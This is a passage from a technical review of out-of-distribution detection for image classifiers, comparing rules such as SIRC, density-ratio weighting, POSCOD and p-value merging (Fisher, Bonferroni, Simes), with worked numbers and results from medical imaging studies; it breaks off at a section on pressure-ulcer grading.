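Adding the two terms depends on the values of the confidence scores, not only on how they rank the images. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two classifiers that gave the same answers and ranked them in the same order, but one never reported a confidence below 90%. Both had an AUROC of 82% for finding errors. In the rule above, the overconfident classifier's estimated loss could never exceed 0.1, so without the density ratio it would stay below the rejection cost of 0.2, even on images that the classifier was almost certain to get wrong.

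### A sloping boundary or two thresholds

If images are plotted by expected loss and density ratio, the best rule accepts those below a straight line that slopes downward. The more doubtful the diagnosis, the less unfamiliarity the system should tolerate. In the example, it should accept a density ratio of up to 3.8 when the expected loss is zero, 2.85 when it is 0.05, and 0.95 when it is 0.15.

Many systems use two separate thresholds instead. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes this design, for example with an energy score for finding OOD images and softmax for finding errors, and proposes measures for it. An image must pass both thresholds to be accepted, so this is the "either" rule for rejection. The thresholds form a corner instead of a slope, and no pair of them can give the best decision on all three of these images:

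| Image | Expected loss | Density ratio | Total | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer, rather unfamiliar image | 0.01 | 3.5 | 0.19 | Accept |
| Doubtful answer, familiar image | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.18 | Accept |
| Doubtful answer, somewhat unfamiliar image | 0.15 | 2 | 0.26 | Reject |

The system accepts the first image only if the threshold on the density ratio is at least 3.5, and the second only if the threshold on expected loss is at least 0.15. The third image passes both thresholds.

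Using two thresholds (the corner) instead of the sloping line may do little harm. Answering on the third image has an expected cost of 0.23, compared with 0.18 for rejecting it, and the two rules disagree only about images that are moderately suspect on both scores. Two thresholds are also easier to explain and to check separately. The sloping line is certain to be better only if the system knows the true expected loss and density ratio, and real scores only roughly approximate these.

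Franc and colleagues compared rules on simulated data, with the OOD examples placed in the middle of one of the classes, where the classifier is confident. Each rule had to accept at least 70% of ID examples and at most 20% of OOD examples. Expected loss alone couldn't meet these limits. The density ratio alone had an error rate of 15.7% on the ID examples it accepted, and the best weighted sum of the two had a rate of 13.3%. The density ratio had the highest error rate of the rules that met the limits, even though its AUROC for OOD detection, 88%, was tied for the best.

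Their results on real images are less striking. They trained a classifier on small everyday photographs and combined softmax with a score based on distance to the nearest training images. With photographs from other classes as the OOD images, the error rate on accepted ID images was 0.68% for softmax, 0.67% for the distance score and 0.65% for the pair. They chose the weight on the same images they used to measure the result, and some of the available weights make the pair almost equivalent to one score or the other, so the pair could hardly have done worse than the better single score. In two of the handwritten-digit tests, a single score had a slightly higher AUROC than the pairs, although they say the pairs beat the other methods on all measures.

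### SIRC, step by step

Xia and Bouganis had already proposed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), which combines two scores without estimating a density ratio. SIRC relies mainly on the softmax score, and the second score affects the result only when it is unusually low.

1. Choose a first score, $S_1$, that separates right answers from wrong ones and has a known maximum. Xia and Bouganis use the largest softmax probability, whose maximum is 1, or the negative of the entropy, whose maximum is 0.

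2. Choose a second score, $S_2$, that tends to be lower for OOD images. They try two that use only the classifier's features. One is the sum of the features' absolute values. The other is the negative of the Residual score, which measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions in which training images vary.

3. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the second score on ID images. This step needs no OOD images.

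4. Set $a = \mu - 3\sigma$ and $b = 1/\sigma$. The first setting places the point where the second score starts to matter below nearly all ID images, and the second puts the score in units of its usual variation.

5. Combine the scores, and reject the image if the result falls below a threshold:

$$C = -\left(S_1^{\max} - S_1\right)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right)$$

The first bracket measures the classifier's uncertainty. The second multiplies that uncertainty by a factor that grows as the second score falls. When the second score is at its mean, the factor is 1.05, which has almost no effect. The factor rises to 2 at three standard deviations below the mean, 8.4 at five and 21.1 at six.

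An ordinary image with a softmax score of 0.60 and a second score at the mean has a combined score of −0.40 × 1.05 = −0.42. An image with a softmax score of 0.95 and a second score six standard deviations below the mean has a combined score of −0.05 × 21.1 = −1.05. The system would reject the second image first, even though the classifier is more confident about it. If that image's second score were five standard deviations below the mean, the two images would have about the same combined score.

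A high second score can't raise an image's confidence above what the first score gives it, because the factor can't fall below 1. This limits the harm a poorly chosen second score can do. When Xia and Bouganis used frames from colonoscopy videos as OOD images for their classifier of everyday images, the Residual score had an AUROC of 38%, worse than chance. ViM, which adds Residual to energy, accepted 45% of the frames, compared with 14% for energy alone. SIRC with entropy and Residual accepted 18.1%, slightly more than the 17.6% for entropy alone.

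Averaged over the nine OOD sets, using SIRC to add Residual to softmax reduced the share of OOD images accepted from 43.3% to 35.0%, while the share of ID errors accepted stayed at 52.1%. More than half of that improvement came from the random noise set, where the share fell from 56.8% to 11.0%. Without that set, the average fell by 3.6 points. On the most closely related classes, SIRC accepted slightly more OOD images than softmax alone (60.0% compared with 59.7%). The results support adding SIRC cautiously, but they don't show that it detects the OOD images that look most like the training data. The only medical images tested were colonoscopy frames and slides of bowel tissue, which served as OOD images for a classifier of everyday photographs.

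### What happens when an artefact makes the classifier confident

SIRC multiplies the classifier's doubt, so it has little to work with when there is hardly any doubt. Using softmax as the first score, write $\hat r$ for the estimated error, $1 - S_1$. The quantity that counts against an image is then

$$-C = \hat r + \hat r\, e^{-b(S_2-a)}.$$

The best rule adds $\mu\, g(x)$ to the expected loss, where $g(x)$ is the density ratio. It can therefore reject an image for its density ratio alone, even when the expected loss is zero. SIRC adds to the estimated error an exponential term that plays a similar role, but multiplies that term by the estimated error. As the softmax score approaches 1, both terms in SIRC approach zero, however unfamiliar the image is.

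The second score loses its effect gradually. Suppose a system rejects every image with a combined score below −0.42, the score of the ordinary image above. The table shows how far below its mean the second score must fall before the system rejects an image.

| Softmax | Standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 6.7 |
| 0.999 | 9.0 |
| 0.9999 | 11.3 |

Each additional 9 in the softmax probability means the second score must be about 2.3 standard deviations more extreme for the system to reject the image. If the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, the system will accept the image regardless of the second score.

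This matters for medical images because an artefact can make a classifier more confident, as Anthony and Kamnitsas found with rulers and annotations. On the robotic surgery frames of Gutbrod and colleagues, average confidence in "grasper" rose from 79% to 94%. At the same threshold, SIRC would reject a frame with 79% confidence if its second score were 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, but at 94% confidence the score would have to be 4.8 below. The rise in confidence therefore makes unfamiliar frames harder to reject in the cases where the second score is most needed.

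Giving the second score more weight can make the system worse at rejecting its own mistakes. Xia and Bouganis plotted softmax against the sum of the features and showed that a straight line could catch more OOD images only by giving up much of softmax's ability to find errors. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the sum of the features is not a density ratio, and a well-chosen curve can therefore work better than a straight line.

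Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, tested this by estimating the density ratio from labelled OOD images, which a hospital would rarely have. They used a classifier that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. To score each rule, they averaged the error rate on accepted ID images and the share of OOD images missed, over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. With SIRC at its default settings, the straight line scored 6.1% on the hardest set of OOD images and SIRC scored 13.2%. When they tuned both rules on the test images, the scores were 5.9% and 6.6%, and SIRC was very slightly ahead on one of the other four sets. Most of the gap on the hardest set therefore came from SIRC's default settings, which Xia and Bouganis chose for a different kind of second score, rather than from the shape of its boundary.

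### Why ID images alone cannot be enough

The density ratio compares OOD images with ID images, but a developer usually has only ID images. Franc and colleagues proved in 2024 that no method that learns from ID images alone can meet the standard of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning for SCOD, unless it has only one way of selecting images to choose from. A method meets this standard if, given enough training images, it will almost certainly find a rule close to the best one, whatever the distributions of images. The result extends an earlier one for OOD detection.

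For example, suppose two hospitals use the same skin classifier, and the OOD images have black ink at one hospital and red ink at the other. Neither ink appears in the training images, so a method that uses only those images must produce the same rule for both hospitals. But each hospital can reject only a limited share of ordinary images, and it should reject the ones that most resemble its own inked images. The method can't learn which ink to expect, even from more training images.

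Under the theorem, detectors trained on ID images can still work, but their success depends on an assumption, stated or not, about OOD images. For example, if OOD images were spread evenly over the feature space, the density ratio would be highest where training images are rarest, and a score that measured their rarity would rank images correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the robotic surgery frames clustered near the "grasper" class instead, so the assumption of an even spread fits them poorly.

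### Learning from unlabelled images

A hospital may not have a labelled collection of OOD images, but it can save the images that reach the classifier. These will be a mixture of ID and OOD images, and nobody needs to sort them. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, had already proposed estimating the parts of an optimal rule and plugging them in, for a slightly different version of the task. The 2024 method of Franc and colleagues, POSCOD, does this with a mixture:

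1. Train the classifier on labelled ID images, and use 1 minus its largest softmax probability as the expected loss.
2. Train a second, two-way classifier to tell the labelled ID images from the unlabelled mixture, using the first classifier's features.
3. Convert the second classifier's output into an estimate of the density ratio.
4. Add the two quantities with the weight from the theorem, and set the threshold so that the system accepts the required share of ID images.

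The conversion must account for the ID images in the mixture. Suppose the two collections are the same size and half of the mixture is OOD. For every two images of an ordinary kind in the ID collection, the mixture contains one. The second classifier should therefore give such an image a two-thirds probability of coming from the ID collection, and this should be the highest probability it gives any image. A standard two-way classifier can output anything up to 1, so Franc and colleagues add a term to its formula that lowers the maximum. This maximum also provides an estimate of the share of OOD images in the mixture.

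The table gives their results for the 1,000-class classifier, using the same measure as before. The rows for existing scores show the best combination they list for each set. Half of the mixture was OOD.

| Rule | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| SIRC, existing scores | 17.0 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
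| Straight line, existing scores | 17.4 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Straight line, POSCOD | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

With existing scores, SIRC is slightly ahead on two sets and the straight line is ahead on three. POSCOD is well ahead on all five, but its mixture included other images from the OOD set used in the test, whereas the existing scores used none. The comparison is therefore good evidence that unlabelled deployment images are valuable, but weaker evidence for POSCOD itself.

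The theorem still applies to POSCOD, which makes assumptions of its own. The corrected formula must fit the data, which it does exactly if the features of ID and OOD images follow normal distributions with the same spread. The OOD images also can't include a sample of ordinary ID images, or the method can't work out the share of OOD images. That share can change after training, but the kinds of OOD image must stay the same, because the system won't have learned the density ratio for a new artefact.

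The method would probably be harder to use in a hospital where OOD images are rare. If 5% of the mixture is OOD, the second classifier should give a perfectly ordinary image a 51% probability of coming from the ID collection and give an image with a density ratio of 4 a 47% probability. The classifier would need many images to learn such a small difference reliably. Franc and colleagues report that their results hold for a wide range of OOD shares, but they tested the method on everyday photographs, which are much easier to collect in large numbers than medical scans.

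A new hospital's scanner could cause a different problem if it changes every image slightly. The mixture would then contain no images quite like the training data, and the second classifier may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the artefacts. If so, the system would treat all of the hospital's images as unfamiliar. Using ordinary images from the same scanner as the ID collection in the second step would help to avoid this, but someone would have to check that those images are ordinary.

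## How are scores on different scales merged into one alarm?

The "either" rule gives each detector its own threshold, so it never compares an energy with a distance. Most other ways of merging two scores do compare them, so the units matter.

In a raw sum, larger scores can overwhelm smaller ones whether or not they are more informative, as Reehorst and Schniter (2025) point out in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*. Suppose a Mahalanobis score uses 512 normally distributed features, so that an ordinary image's score, measured from its own class, averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32. Suppose also that ordinary energies average −10 with a standard deviation of 2. An image with an energy of −4 is very unusual, at three standard deviations above the mean, but its energy raises the sum by only 6 points compared with an average image. That is less than a fifth of the Mahalanobis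 score's standard deviation, so the sum is in practice just the Mahalanobis score.

A high value must also mean the same thing for every score. A high distance indicates an unfamiliar image, while a high softmax probability indicates a familiar one. From here on, a higher score always means a less familiar image.

### Standardised sums

The simplest conversion subtracts a score's mean on ID images and divides by its standard deviation on the same images:

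$$z = \frac{s - m}{\sigma}$$

The merged score is the sum of the two standardized scores, $z_1 + z_2$. CORE is a sum of this kind. Standardizing the scores requires only ID images, and a few hundred give a usable mean and standard deviation. These images should be held out from training. The Mahalanobis formula takes its means and covariance from the training images, so those images tend to lie closer to their class means than new ID images do.

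In the normal example from earlier, OOD images shift a good score by 2 standard deviations, and it catches 63.9% of them at 5% false alarms. If they shift two scores by $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ standard deviations, and the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the sum shifts by

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho}}$$

of its own standard deviations. It catches a share $\Phi(d - 1.645)$ of OOD images, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

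| Second score | Correlation | OOD images caught by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0 | 88% |
| Equally good | 0.5 | 75% |
| Equally good | 1 | 64% |
| Uninformative | 0 | 41% |

The sum does better than the "either" rule, which caught 76.8%, when the second score is equally good and uncorrelated, but worse when the second score is uninformative, where "either" still caught 53.0%. However, the sum can break even with a weaker second score. If uncorrelated, that score needs an AUROC of about 72% in a sum, compared with about 82% under "either" with equally strict detectors.

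Giving the second score half the weight limits the harm if that score is uninformative and sacrifices little detection if it is good. The weighted sum then detects 85% of OOD images with a good second score and 56% with an uninformative one. The best weights depend on how far OOD images shift each score, which can't be measured from ID images.

Adding the two scores lets a normal one offset an abnormal one, because the alarm boundary is a straight line on a plot of the two scores. The table compares the sum with a rule that uses only the more abnormal score. Both rules have a 5% false-alarm rate if the scores are independent.

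| Standardised scores | Sum (flags above 2.33) | Stranger score (flags above 1.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 0 | Accepts | Flags |
| 3.5 and −2 | Accepts | Flags |
| 1.7 and 1.7 | Flags | Accepts |

In the second row, one score is far outside the usual range, but the other indicates an unusually familiar image, so the two cancel. This could happen when an artefact raises the classifier's confidence, as in the robotic surgery frames. Magesh and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which OOD images raise one score by 1 on average and lower the other by 1. The sum then has the same distribution for ID and OOD images, so at a 5% false-alarm rate it catches 5% of OOD images. Two separate thresholds, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, catch about 17%. If OOD images raise both scores by 1, the sum catches about 41% and the separate thresholds about 31%.

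Standardising also leaves any skew, heavy tails and multiple peaks in each score's distribution, because it adjusts only the mean and spread (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024, *Combine and Conquer*). If a score follows an exponential distribution, 1 ordinary image in 100 lies at least 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution. When the scores are added together, the long-tailed one causes most of the false alarms, and the threshold has to rise to limit them.

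Min-max scaling, which stretches each score to run from 0 to 1, is even more fragile. If nearly all ID scores lie between 0 and 10 but one held-out image scores 100, nearly all the scaled scores fall between 0 and 0.1.

### Products

Multiplying scores avoids part of the units problem. Changing the units of one score multiplies every product by the same constant, which doesn't change how the images rank. A product of positive scores therefore needs calibration data only to set the threshold. The boundary is a curve, because doubling one score and halving the other leaves the product unchanged.

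The zero points still matter, and energy has no natural zero because softmax training barely constrains the overall level of the logits. Energy can also be negative, which reverses the other score's ranking.

Multiplying scores also fails when one factor is close to zero. Suppose the combined score is the classifier's uncertainty (1 minus the largest softmax probability) times the distance. An ordinary image with an uncertainty of 0.1 and a distance of 512 scores about 51. An image with an uncertainty of 0.001 and a distance of 900, about 12 standard deviations above average, scores 0.9 and so appears far more familiar. SIRC has a milder version of the same weakness.

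Some strong methods multiply scores together. Reehorst and Schniter describe a detector called CSI that multiplies an image's similarity to its nearest training image by the length of its feature vector. It does this for four rotations of the image and adds the results to four other scores, with weights based on average training values. They regard the formula as a heuristic and note that it doesn't show how to add another score.

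### Ranking against held-out images

A percentile puts any score on a common scale, whatever its units or shape. Set aside $n$ ID images that played no part in training and count how many are at least as strange as the new one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out images at least as strange}}{n + 1}$$

If 29 of 999 held-out images are at least as strange, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. A low p-value marks a strange image.

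If the new image is ID and comes from the same source as the held-out images, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ images. The probability of a p-value of 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any score, even one that can't separate ID from OOD images, so it doesn't indicate how many OOD images the score will catch.

Magesh and colleagues stress that the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out sets a hospital might have collected. With any one set of 199 held-out images, the real false-alarm rate of a 5% threshold will usually be between 2.4% and 8.4%. With 1,999 images, the range narrows to about 4.1% to 6.0%.

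The guarantee also fails if new ID images stop resembling the held-out ones, for instance after a change of scanner or patient mix. Even without such a change, false alarms can concentrate in one group of images. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) addresses this problem for software that draws boxes around objects in everyday photographs and street scenes. In its invented example, ordinary small boxes have an average distance of 10 and ordinary large boxes 0, and OOD boxes of either size lie 2 farther out. A single threshold misses every large OOD box, and AUROC is 71%. Ranking each box only against ID boxes of its own size raises AUROC to 92% and keeps the false-alarm guarantee for each size separately.

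A hospital could similarly rank each scan only against ordinary scans from the same scanner, but it would then need enough held-out images from each scanner.

Small held-out sets also limit how low an image's p-value can go. The minimum is $1/(n+1)$, so with 55 held-out ultrasound scans, about as many as in Anthony and Kamnitsas's ID test set, no p-value can fall below about 0.018. An image slightly more unusual than all 55 scans therefore gets the same p-value as one that is far more unusual.

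### Merging two p-values

If the detectors are equally strict, the "either" rule is the same as setting a threshold on the lowest p-value. Its boundary is a right-angled corner, so an image that is strange enough on one score is flagged however familiar it looks on the other. The rule misses images that are only moderately strange on both.

The Bonferroni method combines the scores' p-values into one by multiplying the lowest by the number of scores. For p-values of 0.04 and 0.03, the result is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. This is valid however the two scores depend on each other, but at a 5% limit the method does not flag this image, even though both p-values are below 0.05.

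Fisher's method adds logarithms instead:

$$F = -2(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2)$$

If the two p-values are independent, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom on ID images, and the combined p-value is $p_1p_2\,(1 - \ln p_1p_2)$. For p-values of 0.04 and 0.03, this is 0.0012 × 7.73, or about 0.009, which is stronger evidence that the image is out-of-distribution than either p-value alone.

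A third method, Simes's, lies between the two. It takes the highest p-value or twice the lowest, whichever is smaller. It needs the p-values to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

| p-values | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| 0.02 and 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The second row shows a typical artefact that only one score detects. Bonferroni flags it at the 5% level, but Fisher's method doesn't, because the ordinary second score offsets the first. Fisher's method has a curved boundary and allows less offsetting than a sum, because the logarithm grows quickly in magnitude as a p-value approaches zero. That advantage depends on having enough held-out images. With only 55, an image that is more unusual than all of them on one score and exactly average on the other gets a combined p-value of 0.051, so Fisher's method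 can't flag it at 5%.

### When the scores are correlated

Fisher's method counts the same evidence twice if the scores overlap. If the second score is an exact copy of the first, a nominal 5% threshold flags 9.3% of in-distribution images.

The correction in *Combine and Conquer*, which Dadalto and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by the statistician Morton Brown, starts from the average and variance of $F$ on ID images. Correlation leaves the average at 4 but raises the variance above the 8 expected under independence. Brown's method replaces the usual distribution with a chi-squared distribution stretched by a factor $c$, with $k'$ degrees of freedom:

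$$c = \frac{\text{variance}}{2 \times \text{average}}, \qquad k' = \frac{2 \times \text{average}^2}{\text{variance}}$$

For two exact copies the variance is 16, so $c = 2$ and $k' = 2$. The 5% threshold for $F$ rises from 9.49 to 11.98, which brings false alarms back to exactly 5%. If the logarithms of the p-values have a correlation of 0.5, p-values of 0.04 and 0.03 combine to about 0.02 instead of 0.009.

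The correction makes the threshold more accurate, but Dadalto and colleagues point out that it doesn't change the order of the images, so AUROC stays the same. A hospital with plenty of ID images can skip the formula and rank each new image's merged score among the merged scores of a fresh set of ID images.

Magesh and colleagues instead choose a rule that tolerates any dependence. They sort the p-values of $K$ scores from lowest to highest and flag the image if, for any position $i$, the $i$-th p-value is at most

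$$\frac{\alpha\, i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K\right)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate. The sum of fractions corrects for the unknown dependence. The margin $\epsilon$ makes possible a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability for the hospital's own held-out set instead of on average over all such sets. A smaller margin requires more held-out images.

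With eleven scores, a 10% limit and the margin left out, the rule flags an image if at least one p-value is below 0.3%, or at least two are below 0.6%, and so on up to all eleven below 3.3%. Bonferroni would flag an image with a single p-value below 0.9%. When an artefact produces a low p-value on only one score, the rule is therefore three times as strict as Bonferroni, and the margin makes it stricter still. In their tests, the false-alarm rate was close to the limit for one network and well below it for another.

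They also compared the method with a vote, which flags an image if at least half of the scores cross their thresholds. In a test using a ResNet34 that classifies small photographs, with house numbers as the OOD images, the vote caught 81.1% of the OOD images and their method caught 97.1%, both at a 10% false-alarm rate. A vote works poorly when fewer than half of the scores respond to a given kind of image.

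### How much the choice of rule matters

The normal example allows a direct comparison at 5% false alarms, with two independent scores. The first score alone catches 64%.

| Rule | Equally good second score | Uninformative second score |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised sum | 88% | 41% |
| Fisher | 86% | 51% |
| Sum of squared strange scores | 84% | 53% |
| Lowest p-value | 77% | 53% |

The third rule is the simplest form of a test proposed by Reehorst and Schniter. It converts each p-value to the corresponding standard normal score, which removes any skew. A score on the strange side then counts as its square and one on the familiar side as zero, so the boundary is a rounded corner. Reehorst and Schniter prefer a form in which a familiar score slightly offsets a strange one, and they report that it beat Fisher, Bonferroni and Simes in their experiments on everyday images.

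In this example, Fisher's method and the rounded corner keep most of the gain from a plain sum, with much less of the loss. Either looks like a better default than the sum when nobody knows whether the second score will respond to the next artefact. The calculation assumes independent, normally distributed scores, so it is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for ranking the methods.

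On real images the differences can be much smaller. Dadalto and colleagues merged 14 detectors for a classifier of everyday photographs and averaged AUROC over eight OOD sets. Fisher's method scored 89.8%, a plain average of standardised scores 89.3%, the lowest p-value 88.5%, and the best single detector 88.4%. Fisher's method beat every single detector on only four of the eight sets, but it was never far behind, whereas several single detectors were best on one set and poor on another. With 14 scores, the lowest p-value has to be very low before the rule flags an image, which probably explains why that rule scored lowest of the three merging methods.

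### Boundaries fitted to the ID scores

A line or a corner ignores how ID images are spread over the plot of scores. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, try to use that information. They require every boundary to be monotone, meaning that a flagged image stays flagged if any of its scores becomes more abnormal. Besides a majority vote, in which a tie counts as OOD, they propose three methods.

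The first method computes the share of ID images that are less strange than the new one on every score, and flags the image if that share is high. It requires no assumptions about how the scores are distributed, but an ordinary value on one score can largely offset an extreme value on another. With two independent scores and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 0.70, so an image stranger than every ID image on the first score is flagged only if it is also stranger than 70% of them on the second. The method is therefore poorly suited to detecting artefacts that affect only one score.

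The second method estimates the same share from a formula. It fits a standard curve to each score and joins the curves with a copula, a function that describes how the scores depend on each other. This needs fewer images than counting, but it fails if the scores don't follow the chosen curves. Errors in the far tails are also hard to notice because few ID images lie there.

The third method uses "centre-outward quantiles". It places reference points on a set of nested spheres and matches them to the ID scores so that the total distance moved is as small as possible. Each ID image takes its rank from the radius of the points matched to it. The boundary encloses all images up to a chosen rank, and the region is extended where necessary to keep it monotone. The boundary can follow the data closely, but calculating it takes a lot of computation when there are many scores, so Novello and colleagues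 also offer a nearest-neighbour version.

All of this uses up ID images. Novello and colleagues split theirs into one set for fitting the boundary, one for choosing among methods and one for the final test. The medical benchmarks described earlier have only a few hundred ID images each, so the same split would leave very few for each purpose.

### Training the merger on OOD examples

With labelled OOD images, a developer can train a model to merge the scores. Logistic regression learns a weight for each score and separates OOD images from the rest with a straight boundary. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can learn almost any boundary. Lee and colleagues used regression in 2018 to weight the layers of their Mahalanobis score. Reliability weights based on labelled examples from the hospital are a milder form of the same idea.

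The model may fit only the kinds of OOD examples it was shown. If they all shift the first score by 2 and leave the second unchanged, the best weight for the second score is zero, and the system catches 63.9% of such images. If the next artefact shifts only the second score, the system catches 5% of the affected images. Weighting the two scores equally would have caught 41% of each kind.

Dadalto and colleagues found this sensitivity when they used OOD labels to search for the best group of four among their 14 detectors. The best group for one of the easier OOD sets shared no detector with the best group for the hardest set. Trained merging therefore suits a hospital that expects more of an artefact it has already collected, such as one brand of pacemaker, but it is risky as protection against unexpected kinds of images.

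### The Complementary Evidence Guard

De la Jara and colleagues tested the lowest-percentile rule with noise and entropy as part of a method they call the Complementary Evidence Guard. The full version combines a base detector with two scores from the same run of the model. "Level" is how strongly the image matches its best class name, and "sharpness" is how far that match stands out from the others. Each score is a standardised sum of one measurement on the whole image and one on its regions. The method uses 1,000 ID images to calculate percentiles and another 1,000 to set the threshold.

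The published FPR95 values use a threshold set on the test images, as is usual, so they don't show how well a threshold chosen in advance would perform.

An audit of seven detectors on 17 ID datasets motivated this approach. The datasets included everyday photographs, drawings, satellite images and handwritten digits, but no medical images. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. The largest logit missed almost no OOD images when the ID images were pets and almost all of them when they were infographics. The Mahalanobis score had the lowest average FPR95 but missed 96% of OOD images on the largest set of everyday photographs. A detector's rank on one dataset poorly predicted its rank on another.

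The audit tested the detectors without the guard. On the five tasks from the earlier noise comparison, the full guard reduced the softmax-based score's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Handwritten digits make up a third of that average. With the digits excluded and the other four tasks weighted equally, the average fell from 48.5% to 37.5%. FPR95 fell from 82.4% to 56.8% on one set of small photographs, but only from 60.0% to 53.9% on the largest set.

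De la Jara and colleagues also merged the same three percentiles in other ways, averaged over five base detectors.

| Rule | OOD images missed |
|---|---|
| Base detector alone | 49.9% |
| Average percentile | 35.3% |
| Lowest percentile | 30.6% |
| Simes | 29.9% |
| Fisher | 29.6% |

Averaging percentiles does badly because it limits how much one very low percentile can count. An image with percentiles of 0.1% and 60% averages about 30%, so it looks more ordinary than one with 5% and 50%, which averages 27.5%. Fisher's method ranks the first image as much more unusual. It also beat taking the lowest percentile overall, though only by a point. De la Jara and colleagues kept the lowest percentile on principle, because under Fisher's method two ordinary scores can cancel a warning from the third.

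Under the strict rule, one noisy score can raise false alarms that no other score can cancel. A softer version gives the base detector's percentile two thirds of the weight and the lowest percentile one third. In the nine-model test described earlier, it reduced misses by only 1.5 points on average, but the largest increase in misses on any task fell from 16 points to 1. De la Jara and colleagues chose the weights after seeing where the strict rule failed, so the softer version still needs a test on new data.

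## What gains have been measured on medical images, and when was there none?

To show that a second detector helps, a study needs three results on the same images: the confidence score alone, the second detector alone, and the two combined. It should also count the false alarms and state whether the researchers chose the weights or thresholds using out-of-distribution images like those in the test. The two-filter experiment on skin and ultrasound images, for example, combined both scores but let the number of false alarms vary.

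Five studies from 2026 meet these requirements to different degrees. Yue, Treanor and colleagues added two scores together on endoscopy images (*DBMF*), and *SABRE* averaged up to nine on tissue images. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues combined four scores on chest X-rays (*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*). Güneş compared two scores on CT images but didn't combine them (*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models*). Han, Choi and colleagues trained a separate network to check a system that grades pressure ulcers (*A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging*).

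| Study | ID images | OOD images | Combination | False alarms | Settings chosen with test-type OOD images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Healthy digestive tract | Disease and treatment | Weighted sum | Fixed at 5% | Unclear |
| Han and colleagues | Pressure ulcers | Normal skin, other wounds | Gate after the wound detector | Counted | Normal skin yes, other wounds no |
| Güneş | CT images of organs | Tissue and skin images | None | AUROC only | No |
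| *SABRE* | Five kinds of bowel tissue | Three other kinds | Weighted average | AUROC only | Yes |
| Almughamisi and colleagues | Chest X-rays | Limb X-rays | "Either" rule | About 5% per score | No |

### A gain on endoscopy images

Yue and colleagues used two public collections of images from inside the digestive tract. Images of normal anatomy were ID, and images showing disease or treatment, such as polyp removal, were OOD. Both groups show the same organs, so this is near-OOD detection, and the task is close to finding disease.

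Yue and colleagues took their confidence score from a network that matches each image to short written descriptions of the healthy classes. The score is the sum of the image's similarities to every class except the best match, minus its similarity to the best match. With three classes, similarities of 10, 2 and 1 give a score of −7, while similarities of 5, 4 and 4 give a score of 3. An image that clearly belongs to one class therefore gets a lower score, which means it looks more familiar. The second detector is the Mahalanobis distance, measured on the features of an ordinary classifier. They standardised the two scores and added them, weighting the Mahalanobis distance one to three times as heavily as the confidence score.

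The table shows AUROC (%), with FPR95 (%) in brackets. DeiT is a vision transformer.

| Network and collection | Confidence score | Distance score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Kvasir-v2 | 88.1 (42.6) | 91.5 (30.4) | 92.1 (25.7) |
| ResNet18, GastroVision | 79.0 (77.7) | 74.3 (76.3) | 81.5 (67.6) |
| DeiT, Kvasir-v2 | 92.3 (34.5) | 92.1 (22.9) | 94.6 (18.4) |
| DeiT, GastroVision | 82.1 (64.0) | 82.5 (60.5) | 85.8 (51.9) |

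The combination beat the better single score in all four tests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 4.5 to 8.7 percentage points fewer OOD images. The smallest AUROC gain, 0.6 points on Kvasir-v2, could be chance, because that test has only 600 ID images and its AUROC has a sampling error of almost a point either way. But FPR95 improved in all four tests, and these results are the clearest evidence of a gain among the five studies.

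The gain was smaller than two unrelated scores would have produced. The two scores in the last row are about equally good. If they were normally distributed and uncorrelated within each group, the formula for a standardised sum would give an AUROC of about 90.5%. The actual AUROC was 85.8%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5. Yue and colleagues don't report the correlation or count the images that both scores missed, so the 0.5 is only an estimate.

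Combining scores accounts for only 8.6 points of the paper's headline 24.8-point improvement in FPR95. The best existing detector had an FPR95 of 76.7%. The new distance score alone lowered this to 60.5%, about two thirds of the improvement, and adding the other score lowered it to 51.9% (last row).

Even a standard Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 94.5% with DeiT on Kvasir-v2, practically the same as the combination's, but its miss rate for OOD images was 3.5 percentage points higher at a 5% false-alarm rate. Yue and colleagues took that result from an earlier paper.

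It is also unclear how they chose the weight, because the paper gives a range for it but doesn't describe a validation set. If they compared weights on the test images, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

### A separately trained check for pressure ulcers

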